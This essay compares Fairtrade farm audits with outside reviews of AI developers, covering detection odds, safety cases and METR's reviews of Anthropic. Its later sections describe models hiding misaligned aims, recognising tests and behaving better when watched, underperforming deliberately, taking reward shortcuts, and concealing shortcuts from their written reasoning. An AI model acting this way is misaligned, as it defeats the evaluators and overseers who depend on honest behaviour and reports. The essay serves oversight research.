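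The value of a clean result depends on how often the test would catch a bad model. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has hidden bad aims. If the test catches half of such models, a clean result lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 5 percent. If it catches only one in ten, the estimate falls only to about 9 percent. A developer can measure the catch rate by deliberately training a bad aim into a model and asking testers to find it, though an aim that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one.

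The public cares most about the claim that overall risk is low, and nothing an auditor could observe in time would refute it. In August, Anthropic estimated that misalignment risk was "low". If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, which most people would not call low, there would still be an even chance of going 69 years without one, so a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

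OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. The company promises not to deploy highly capable models until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but it decides what counts as sufficient. FLOCERT's 2 percent tolerance for mixed-up coffee may be too generous, but a shopper can at least look it up and object to it.

### Certifying the company's management

One way around these difficulties is to check how a company manages danger instead of how dangerous its models are. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI "management system", meaning the policies and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. To be certified, a company needs an AI policy, people with clear responsibilities, a process for assessing risks, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. An outside certifier checks that the company has these things and uses them.

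ISO 42001 sets no limit on what a model can do. A company could in principle identify a serious danger, record it properly, have the responsible manager accept it, and still keep its certificate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform the company's approach. Listing the standard does not mean that a certifier has checked the company against it, and even a certificate would not show that OpenAI's models were safe.

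Fairtrade uses the same method. FLOCERT requires federations of cooperatives to run an internal management system, with a person in charge, internal inspectors, annual inspections and sanctions. The federation's inspectors can reach far more farms than FLOCERT's auditors, so the auditors check whether the federation's system works. This seems a sensible way to cover thousands of smallholdings, but much of the evidence about the farms then comes from the organisation that holds the certificate.

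### Safety cases

A safety case starts from the claim people care about, for example that a training run won't cause serious harm. The developer breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they support the main one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, defined safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and noted that other safety-critical industries use them. OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

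OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI says it had introduced safety cases by November.

The precautions in the November announcement are enough to sketch a simple case. The main claim might be that a model in training won't do harm over the internet. The supporting claims would be:

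- The training environment has no connection to the internet.
- If the model finds a connection anyway, a monitor will notice and stop the job automatically.
- If the automatic stop fails, staff can halt the model's output within 35 seconds.
- The model can't do serious harm before it stops.

An outsider could test the monitor by secretly opening a connection, and could time the halt order. The claim about how much harm a model can do in 35 seconds is harder to test because it is a judgement about the model's abilities.

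How the claims fit together also needs checking. Suppose the model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a connection, and the monitor has a 1 in 20 chance of missing it. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 2,000. But a model clever enough to find a connection might also be clever enough to avoid the monitor. If it always did, the chance of both would be 1 in 100, twenty times higher. Writing the argument down lets a critic spot the assumption of independence, which they could easily miss in a general statement that the company has several layers of defence.

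Critics of management systems and safety cases object that an organisation can produce excellent paperwork about something dangerous. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the document as a form-filling exercise and missed the most important dangers. An AI developer that has never had a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

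Auditors can check more than the paperwork. FLOCERT gives a failing mark to a management system that exists but "is not followed in practice", and an ISO auditor can pick a real incident and ask for proof of what the company did about it. Outsiders can also challenge the specific claims in a safety case, if the company lets them see it before the model is deployed. The Nimrod aircraft had already crashed when Haddon-Cave showed where its safety case went wrong.

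This is a good reply where auditors can run their own tests, as they could with the monitor and the halt order. It is much weaker where the case depends on a model having no hidden aims. The evidence for that would again be mostly tests that had found nothing, and a better-organised document would not make those tests more likely to catch a model that was hiding something.

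## Why farm audits miss violations

A clean farm audit is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the audit was likely to catch a violation. The same is true of a test for a model's hidden aims. FLOCERT publishes its audit rules in enough detail for an outsider to roughly estimate the chance of catching a violation, which can be very low for violations that happen only during the harvest.

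The audits do find problems. FLOCERT (2024) reported an average of 5.9 non-conformities per audit, but that average excludes any violations the auditors missed.

### A FLOCERT audit from start to finish

Under the July 2026 rules, FLOCERT audits a cooperative or plantation before certifying it and again at the start of each new three-year cycle. These initial and renewal audits cover every criterion that applies at the time. In between, FLOCERT may conduct up to two "confirmation" audits, which focus on earlier failures and what it considers that producer's biggest risks.

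Fairtrade International's *Requirements for Assurance Providers* (2023) set a minimum of three audits per cycle for high-risk producers, two for medium-risk producers and one for low-risk producers. A low-risk producer has a good record over more than one cycle and receives little premium money, for example less than $150,000. A small cooperative with a good record could therefore go about three years without an audit. However, Fairtrade International's system report of June 2026 gives the minimum as a renewal audit and one surveillance audit per cycle, which would mean at least two. FLOCERT had about 6,000 customers, including traders, and carried out 3,492 audits in 2025, an average of roughly one per customer every 21 months (FLOCERT, 2026).

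FLOCERT assigns each audit to a quarter of the year, and the auditor contacts the cooperative at least four weeks before the quarter ends to agree a date. If the cooperative turns down three dates, FLOCERT can impose one, or move the audit to another quarter if the cooperative gives good reasons in writing. At least two weeks before the visit, the auditor sends a letter saying what the audit will cover. The cooperative can also look up the checklist online. The cooperative needs some notice to find the papers and make sure the right people are there, but this also gives a manager at least two weeks to fix or hide problems.

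The visit starts with an opening meeting, where the auditor explains the plan and asks how the organisation works. The auditor then inspects farms and processing sites, reads personnel and sales records, and compares a selection of contracts and invoices. In a "hybrid" audit, the cooperative uploads its documents before the visit, and the auditor uses it mainly to check them against what people say.

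One auditor normally does all this. FLOCERT (2026) says an audit typically takes one to three days, and Fairtrade International requires at least a day and a half for a producer's initial or renewal audit. In its report for 2007, FLO described full audits lasting from four days to six or seven weeks. Audits may have become much shorter since then, although FLOCERT's figure may include quick checks on traders.

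FLOCERT's rules for interviews are sensible. Auditors are told to speak to a representative sample of members and workers, individually and in groups of up to 25, without the board or managers present. Women also have separate group discussions. Auditors have to ask about pay or overtime in a way that keeps managers from working out who answered. The people to interview include workers hired by individual members, so an auditor who came to a farm like Vasquez's at the right time should now talk to someone like him.

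Fairtrade International sets the minimum number of interviews by the size of the organisation:

| Members or workers | Minimum number of people interviewed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 10 |
| 50–100 | 15 |
| 101–500 | 20 |
| 501–1,000 | 25 |
| More than 1,000 | 30 |

This rule specifies how many people to interview, not how many farms to cover, so 30 interviews could cover 30 farms or only a few. The auditor, not the cooperative, must choose the sample.

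Auditors have little time to interview workers. Fairtrade International recommends 15 to 30 minutes for an individual interview, so 30 interviews would take 7.5 to 15 hours. Three full working days give an auditor about 24 hours, which also have to cover reading the records, holding the meetings and travelling between farms. Group interviews save time, but a picker then has to discuss his wages in front of his coworkers. FLOCERT argues that a group can help people speak up, which is probably true when everyone has the same grievance.

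If the workers don't speak the auditor's language, the certified organisation has to supply interpreters, who are often other workers. The auditor chooses one and must stop the audit if none is good enough. Even so, a worker might have to complain about the farmer through another of the farmer's employees.

At the closing meeting, the auditor presents the non-conformities, the cooperative proposes how to correct each one, and both sides sign the report. An evaluator, who may sometimes be the auditor, can then confirm, change or delete the findings, and someone who took no part in the evaluation makes the final decision. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, this decision comes more than nine months after the audit, long after seasonal pickers would have gone home.

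### How often FLOCERT arrives without warning

FLOCERT uses unannounced audits for sensitive matters, especially after a concrete allegation or where it has identified a risk in a particular country or product, according to its *Our Approach to Credibility*. The auditor normally arrives with a letter and without notice, and a producer who refuses entry risks immediate suspension.

Unannounced visits are always confirmation audits, so a producer knows in advance about the audits that decide whether it gets or renews a certificate.

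Fairtrade International requires "a minimum number of unannounced audits" but leaves the number to the certifier's own policy. When FLOCERT announced its 2025 results, it gave the total number of audits but not the number that were unannounced, so a shopper can't tell from either document what share were unannounced. The figure presumably exists, because FLOCERT has to report on its unannounced audits to Fairtrade International.

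### Why the date matters more than the number of farms

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A cooperative has 1,000 farms, and 50 of them (5 percent) underpay their pickers. The auditor visits 32 farms at random and interviews someone on each, which is more than the 25 interviews required for a group of this size. The chance of visiting at least one of the underpaying farms is:

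*1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81 percent*

That would be a fairly good audit, if the auditor could see the underpayment on any day of the year. But suppose the pickers are there only for the harvest, which lasts a tenth of the year, and the audit falls on a random date. Nine times out of ten, the auditor will find no pickers to ask. The chance of catching an offender is then:

*0.1 × 81 percent ≈ 8 percent*

The general formula is:

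*chance of detection = s × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)*

Here *p* is the share of farms that break the rule, *n* is the number of farms the auditor visits, and *s* is the chance that the audit takes place while the breach is visible. As the auditor visits more farms, the part in brackets gets closer to 1 but can never exceed it. The chance of detection can therefore never exceed *s*, however many farms the auditor visits:

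| Farms visited | Audit during the harvest | Audit on a random date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 4% |
| 32 | 81% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

Visiting all 1,000 farms on a random date would be very expensive and still leave a 90 percent chance of catching no violators. Auditors would be ten times as likely to detect violations if they visited the same 32 farms during the harvest rather than on a random date.

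Repeating the audit helps more slowly. Three audits on separate random dates, the minimum for a high-risk producer, would raise the chance from 8 percent to about 22 percent over the cycle. The extra visits would add nothing if the auditor came in the same quiet month each time.

An auditor who finds one underpaying farm can still miss the others. In this example, an auditor who visits 32 farms would reach an average of only 1.6 of the 50 that underpay. Each underpaying farm has about a 3 percent chance of being visited, even if the audit takes place at harvest time. Pickers on the underpaying farms that the auditor doesn't visit have to hope that the cooperative responds to one or two bad findings by checking every other farm.

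The Rainforest Alliance's audit in Peru missed the low pay because it took place outside the harvest. According to the extract in NextBillion, Chris Wille, the organisation's chief of sustainable agriculture, said in 2006 that it knew of the problem and was working on a plan.

Auditors would hardly have needed a bigger sample to reach a farm that was underpaying. The lowest share of underpaying certified farms that fits Weitzman's five visits is 28 percent. Even at that share, an auditor who visited ten random certified farms during the harvest would have had a 96 percent chance of reaching at least one that was underpaying.

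Fairtrade International requires an announced audit to take place when the producer "is in operation" and the auditor can observe activities relevant to certification. For coffee this ought to mean the harvest, but a cooperative is also in operation when it is milling and shipping the beans. In the same document, Fairtrade suggests holding the initial audit of a producer with a seasonal crop within three months after the last harvest ended, when many pickers may already have left.

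It is reasonable to audit after the harvest, even though that may be a bad time to check on the pickers. The delivery records are complete by then, which makes it the best time to check whether the cooperative sold more coffee than its members grew. Auditing everyone at harvest would also require a lot of auditors for a few weeks, at least in regions where all the coffee ripens together.

Wage records can make up for some of this, because an auditor can report a breach from any time since the last visit if the farmer recorded what he really paid.

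Auditors can miss overcrowded housing in the same way. *Certified Rainforest Alliance coffee farm in Colombia had overcrowded housing* (Dallabrida, 2025) describes La Arboleda, a large farm that needs about 500 workers at harvest. An auditor who came when the dormitories were empty could count the beds but couldn't see how many people slept there. The Rainforest Alliance announced a new audit after the report.

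### What workers on South African wine farms described

The season should matter less on a wine estate, where permanent workers are present all year and many live on the farm. An auditor can still miss violations there if the managers know the audit date and the workers are afraid to talk.

Fairtrade first certified South African wine farms in the early 2000s. It had designed its system for smallholders, but large, mostly white-owned estates dominate the country's wine industry. *Broken promises*, by Rossi and Hofstatter, quotes a June 2025 paper by Joshua Bell and Sally Matthews of Rhodes University that explains why Fairtrade certified these farms. The hope was that certification would benefit "marginalised black workers" there and perhaps reduce gender inequality and paternalism.

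In December 2025, the South African outlet Oxpeckers published an investigation by Rossi and Hofstatter that drew on accounts from more than 30 workers on 11 wineries in the Western Cape. Several described audits that the farm had staged. A woman living on a farm near Malmesbury said that workers had to clean everything before the auditors came, and that on the day managers sent outspoken workers to distant parts of the vineyard while more compliant ones gave the interviews. Other workers complained that supervisors were present, and one said, "We can't tell the truth."

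A worker at Merwida, a certified estate near Rawsonville, said auditors picked a few people and spoke to them only briefly. Denile Samuel of the Women on Farms Project, a local NGO, said a mobile toilet, protective equipment and drinking water would appear the day before an audit. She suspected a conflict of interest was partly to blame, since farms pay for their own certification.

If supervisors did sit in on interviews, the auditors broke FLOCERT's rules or didn't realise who was in the room. It is harder to guard against managers sending workers to a distant vineyard. An auditor who chooses at random from the workers nearby follows the sampling rule, but the managers have already decided who is nearby. It would help if auditors picked names from the payroll and insisted on seeing those people.

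The formula can allow for concealment. Let *d* be the chance that an auditor who visits an offending farm at the right time recognises the offence. If each farm hides its problems separately, the chance of detection becomes:

*s × (1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ)*

If *d* is 25 percent in the coffee example, the chance of catching an offender during the harvest falls from 81 percent to 33 percent, and on a random date it falls to about 3 percent. Visiting more farms would still help. But if a cooperative uses its two weeks' notice to hide the same problem on every farm, more visits won't help, for the same reason they don't help in the wrong season.

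The workers also described problems with the paperwork that auditors rely on. Fairtrade promises workers control of the premium, but the chairman of one farm's premium committee said he had no access to its bank account. A committee member at another estate received typed accounts to sign, and said managers had even wanted a signature for discussions the member had missed. With those signatures, the records would look in order to an auditor.

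About thirty workers are too few to represent the thousands on certified estates. Most of them asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or homes, so outsiders can't easily check what they said. But the same fear would make them less candid with an auditor whom the manager had just shown around the farm. Bell's doctoral thesis, *Social upgrading or dependency?*, describes the South African wine industry as defined by "farm paternalism and dependency". Samuel bases her criticism on 30 years of work in the field and a Women on Farms Project survey of 50 workers from 18 Fairtrade farms.

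Pierre van der Merwe, who co-owns Merwida, disagreed. He called the audits "rigorous and independent" and said that the company followed Fairtrade's rules in full. He said workers could send him written complaints and an outside consultant would help with difficult ones. Written complaints would have been little use to Francis Flippies, who had worked on a farm attached to Merwida for nearly two decades and could not read. She told Rossi and Hofstatter that she had initialled a document without knowing it was her resignation, but van der Merwe said that she had known.

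Fairtrade offered the journalists an interview with its staff and someone from FLOCERT, then cancelled it. A spokesperson said that Fairtrade International would "evaluate following the publication of your story" and encouraged the journalists to report any violations to FLOCERT. This response did not address the claim that farms were staging audits.

Some accounts were positive. On a farm near Paarl, the chairperson of the premium committee said that managers had no say in how the workers spent the money and that the accounts were posted on a noticeboard where anyone could read them. He said the farm had to make improvements when an audit found problems, and added, "And they do it." Several workers elsewhere also said that Fairtrade had made pesticide use safer. Audits can evidently lead to improvements, though the Paarl workers already had the power and information to contradict their managers.

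Other researchers had doubts about the wine farms before Oxpeckers did. In *Fairtrade Wine in South Africa*, Bell and Matthews (2023) asked whether the label guaranteed better conditions for workers in an industry with a long history of exploitation. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported on a study in which most of the 30 farmworkers interviewed did not know their farm was certified.

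*The illusion of assurance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that campaigns on corporate abuses, blames missed violations on pre-announced visits, superficial checklists and lack of time. In 2024, SOMO and the Brazilian NGO Conectas reported signs of forced labour on several certified coffee plantations in Brazil. Fair World Project's *Fair Trade Certification in 2022* (2023) quotes a study that judged auditing and certification "largely ineffective in rooting out forced labour" in tea and cocoa. SOMO and Fair World Project both argue against relying on audits, so they have reason to choose damaging evidence. Their examples show that certified farms can have serious problems, but they don't show what share of violations auditors miss.

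### Complaints from people who are there every day

FLOCERT says it invites complaints because workers see what happens on a farm between audits, while it "obviously cannot be physically onsite with our customers around the clock". Zonneveld said much the same in 2006, but FLOCERT now offers farmers and workers a WhatsApp channel for reporting violations.

Anyone can make an allegation, even anonymously. Fairtrade International's rules require the certifier to acknowledge it within ten working days and close the case within six months of accepting it. The certifier must tell the person who complained what it did and whether it found the allegation justified. Anyone unhappy with how the certifier handled the case can complain to Fairtrade International.

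The certifier also has to protect confidential sources. It can use what they say to decide where to look, but it can't treat it as proof of a non-conformity unless it can verify it in some other way. This is fair to the accused farmer, but if a picker was paid in cash and has gone home, there may be no evidence left to check his account against.

The six-month deadline is also long for a seasonal worker. The harvest in the invented cooperative lasts about five weeks, so a certifier could meet the deadline and still decide long after the last picker had left. A worker also has to know that the farm is certified before he would think to contact FLOCERT. Vasquez didn't know, and neither did most of the workers in the study that Down To Earth reported.

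A complaint may not reach the companies with the most influence over the farm, either. In *How Fairtrade supports access to remedy in global supply chains*, Fairtrade International tells companies that it does not share individual grievance cases with buyers. There are good reasons to keep a frightened worker's complaint private, but a roaster can't pressure a supplier over a case it doesn't know about. In the same document, Fairtrade International acknowledges that it "cannot fully prevent all violations".

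SOMO recommends "worker- and community-driven monitoring tools". The best-known example is the Fair Food Program, which the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, extended to most of Florida's tomato industry in 2011. Farmworkers from the coalition visit the farms to teach pickers their rights, and the growers pay the pickers to attend. Pickers can call a complaint line at any hour. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates the calls and audits the farms, aiming to interview at least half the workers.

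The programme can enforce its rules because McDonald's, Walmart and other large buyers have signed legally binding agreements to pay a small premium and to stop buying tomatoes from any grower the council suspends. By contrast, a suspended Fairtrade producer can usually keep selling to its existing Fairtrade buyers, up to half the previous year's volume, and one that loses its certificate can still sell the same crop as ordinary coffee. According to Gaynor, the Peruvian farms sold only a small part of their crop on Fairtrade terms, so they had much less to lose than a Florida grower.

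Workers have brought well over a thousand complaints through the Fair Food Program, and growers have repaid wages and dismissed supervisors for sexual harassment as a result. In the years before the programme began, federal prosecutors had won several slavery cases against labour bosses in Florida's fields. The programme's results are impressive, though much of the evidence comes from the programme itself. The number of complaints is also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that conditions had got worse or that more workers trusted the complaint line.

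The Florida programme would also be difficult to copy in Peru. Florida has fairly few tomato growers, which are large and sell to a few very large companies. Peruvian coffee comes from thousands of smallholdings, and trainers would have to reach all their pickers during the harvest. Many of the farmers were poor too, so cutting off their sales might ruin them without getting the pickers paid. Even in Florida, the programme depends on companies agreeing to join, and the hamburger chain Wendy's refused for years.

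Fairtrade could adopt some cheaper measures on farms without any agreement from buyers, because its rules for textile factories already include them. For those factories, Fairtrade International requires certifiers to contact local unions or labour rights groups before every announced audit and to hold some worker interviews away from the workplace when feasible and advisable. Auditors also leave their organisation's contact details with a committee at the factory, so workers' representatives can report problems between visits. Under FLOCERT's general rules for farms, interviews with outside union representatives are decided case by case. Seasonal pickers may have no union, but an auditor could still meet them in the nearest village instead of on the farm.

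## What outside reviewers of AI developers can observe

An auditor who distrusts a farm manager can talk to the pickers in the next village, but a reviewer of an AI company has no similar independent source. The models, the test results and the records of what the models did are all on the company's computers, and the staff who could explain them owe the company confidentiality. The reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show, plus what anyone can learn by using the public product.

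### What each kind of access allows

Anyone with an account can test the public version of a model. One example may be enough to show that the model has an ability or that a safeguard fails. But if the model doesn't write a piece of attack code, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows a reviewer what it could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The reviewer also has to test the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

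The upper limit of a model's abilities is difficult to find. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and Anthropic had supplied a little extra evidence.

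Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary. A reviewer who can read the original reasoning may be able to see whether a model solved a problem or worked around it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its release in September, Anthropic gave it access to the model with its reasoning visible for ten business days. A farm audit lasts one to three days. But METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, namely scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and supplemented this with only a few tests of its own.

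The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A reviewer who can work with them can retrain the model to see whether it was holding an ability back, or examine its internal activity while it answers. Companies guard the weights because anyone who copied them would have the model. But the company can run the experiments on its own machines, so the reviewer doesn't need a copy.

Internal documents show what a company knew when it made a claim. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions, so METR could compare the public text with the full text. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

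Reviewers can also find plain mistakes by reading closely. In May METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic had cited the survey in its February risk report, where it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also objected to the small sample, in which a single answer matters more.

Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as how often staff skip a procedure. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff for the 2025 review. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, as with the workers on the South African wine farms.

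Reviewers also need to see the systems a company uses only internally. In its August risk report, Anthropic covers "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, and argues that catastrophic harm from outside customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from its own use. An audit of the public product would therefore miss the internal use that Anthropic considers more dangerous. In the February and March pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. This access was probably the most useful part of the pilot, since outsiders could not have learned much about those models any other way.

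In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, an auditor examines a particular system with limited time and access. At the highest, auditing is continuous and meant to be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors at higher levels need more non-public information and take less on trust.

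The levels describe how demanding an audit is, so a reckless developer could receive a terrible report from an audit at the highest level, and a careful developer might have had only the weakest kind of audit. A FLOCERT visit on an agreed date, using records the cooperative keeps, would presumably rank near the bottom.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims

The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published for METR on 20 October would also be near the bottom, or below it, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

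According to a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), some weaknesses in the company's monitoring appear only in the internal, unredacted version. There is an obvious case for keeping them private, since a list of gaps in a security system would help anyone trying to get past it. But the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had no way to know that they were overestimating the monitoring.

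The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

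It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject most of the argument for it, but the two judgements fit together. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to have bad aims and also be able to act on them. Suppose a reviewer can't put the chance of serious hidden misalignment any lower than 20 percent, but thinks a misaligned model would have only a 1 in 200 chance of pulling off something catastrophic. The risk is then:

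*0.2 × 0.005 = 0.1 percent*

If the next model is more capable and the second figure rises to 1 in 10, the risk becomes 2 percent, twenty times as high, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model's aims. These numbers are invented, but they show why a "low" risk estimate that depends on models being weak goes out of date quickly, and Anthropic has released several models since July.

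The structure of Anthropic's argument also helps to explain why it is hard to establish that a model has no hidden aims. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four smaller claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
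- It is also "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training these models went through produced it.
- The company's tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the four reasons is as strong as the claim they support. Together they could still justify it if they are independent, because several moderately good reasons can add up to a very good one. But they may share a weakness: if Anthropic's tests can't detect a model that hides its aims well, they may have missed the same fault in earlier models, and the company's good experience with those models would then add very little. Anthropic acknowledges some of this in its list of limitations, saying that the models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

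METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict before. In its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". From the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field of research. A reviewer without independent evidence would have had to either trust the company or reject a conclusion that was probably true.

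Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its feedback before publication led to small changes in wording and some improvements in method, but Jurkovic and colleagues said none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. Readers still have to consider what would have happened to a harsher one, although reviewers who disclosed the veto power at the top of this review would presumably have found some way to let people know.

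### More access and less to publish

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a good reason on safety grounds and also commercially convenient.

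METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the companion review of the risk report, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know roughly what was withheld.

The October reviewers saw little but could publish all of their reasoning. Reviewers in November had much more access, which is better for finding problems, and METR used it to conclude that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. However, outsiders have to take much of that review on trust because they cannot check whether METR read the evidence correctly. This matters more because METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's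 researchers were very uncertain about it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside groups could usefully check companies' commitments, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove. In her view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on experts' private judgement. METR's reviewers are partly inventing the rules as they go, whereas a financial auditor applies rules that other accountants know and can criticise.

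This seems right about claims such as "misalignment risk is low". It is less of a problem for narrower claims that auditors can already test, such as how quickly a company can halt a training job.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The equivalent on a coffee farm would be an inspector living with the pickers for the whole harvest, which is close to what Zonneveld said no certifier could do.

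Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this pledge and answers the title's question with "No." Gyges objects partly to METR's social ties to the industry, but also makes two arguments that bear on what METR can observe: it has too few staff for the job, and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gives them. Amodei had compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. However, a bank can't remove its supervisor for asking awkward questions, while a reviewer who depends on an AI company's permission has to worry about losing access.

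### Models that recognise a test

A farm manager gets at least two weeks' notice of a routine FLOCERT audit. Even without notice, an AI model may detect from the wording or the setting that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Many tests in 2025 were evidently quite easy to spot. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Given a random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with a reported score, would give the test the higher rating 83 percent of the time. Guessing would get 50 percent, and the human comparison group got 92 percent.

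A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated tester. This is a minimum, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to go with such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside reviewer with access only to the finished product could not have done that experiment.

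By February 2026, Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no clear evidence of misalignment. But Apollo gave no formal assessment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo thought the results would not be strong evidence for or against misalignment without much more work.

In its March review of Anthropic's case on the same model, METR (2026) also raised evaluation awareness as a weakness of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic wrote in its August report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

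Here is how much it could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises 90 percent of tests. The rate that the testers measure will be:

*0.1 × 1 percent = 0.1 percent*

The reviewers will think the model is ten times safer than it is. Running more tests would only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number, just as visiting more coffee farms outside the harvest does little to find underpaid pickers.

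A farm manager who cleans up before the auditor arrives knows what he is hiding, but a model that behaves better in tests might be concealing bad aims or might just have learned in training that this sort of question calls for a careful answer. The result is equally misleading for the auditor either way, though concealed bad aims would be much more worrying.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Models are supposed to break into simulated systems in such a test, so they may have done more damage than they would have if they had known the systems were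 real. It would still be reassuring if a model checked that a system was simulated before breaking into it.

One remedy is to study what models do in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. Reviewers need the company's records to do this, but customers' privacy limits what they may read. Records of the company's own staff using the models are easier to share.

### When the written reasoning stops being reliable

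A reviewer who can read a model's reasoning may see it write "this looks like a test" or "I'll skip the hard part". This is a large advantage over a farm auditor, who can't read the manager's thoughts. But developers can damage this source of evidence by accident, as Google found.

During training, models sometimes learn to take shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the checks but doesn't work. In one training run at Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google reported, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent.

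At the start of the run, the model took 11.2 percent of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, the share was 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones went from:

*100 × 11.2 percent ≈ 11 to 126 × 36.4 percent ≈ 46*

Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a dramatic improvement while the problem was getting worse.

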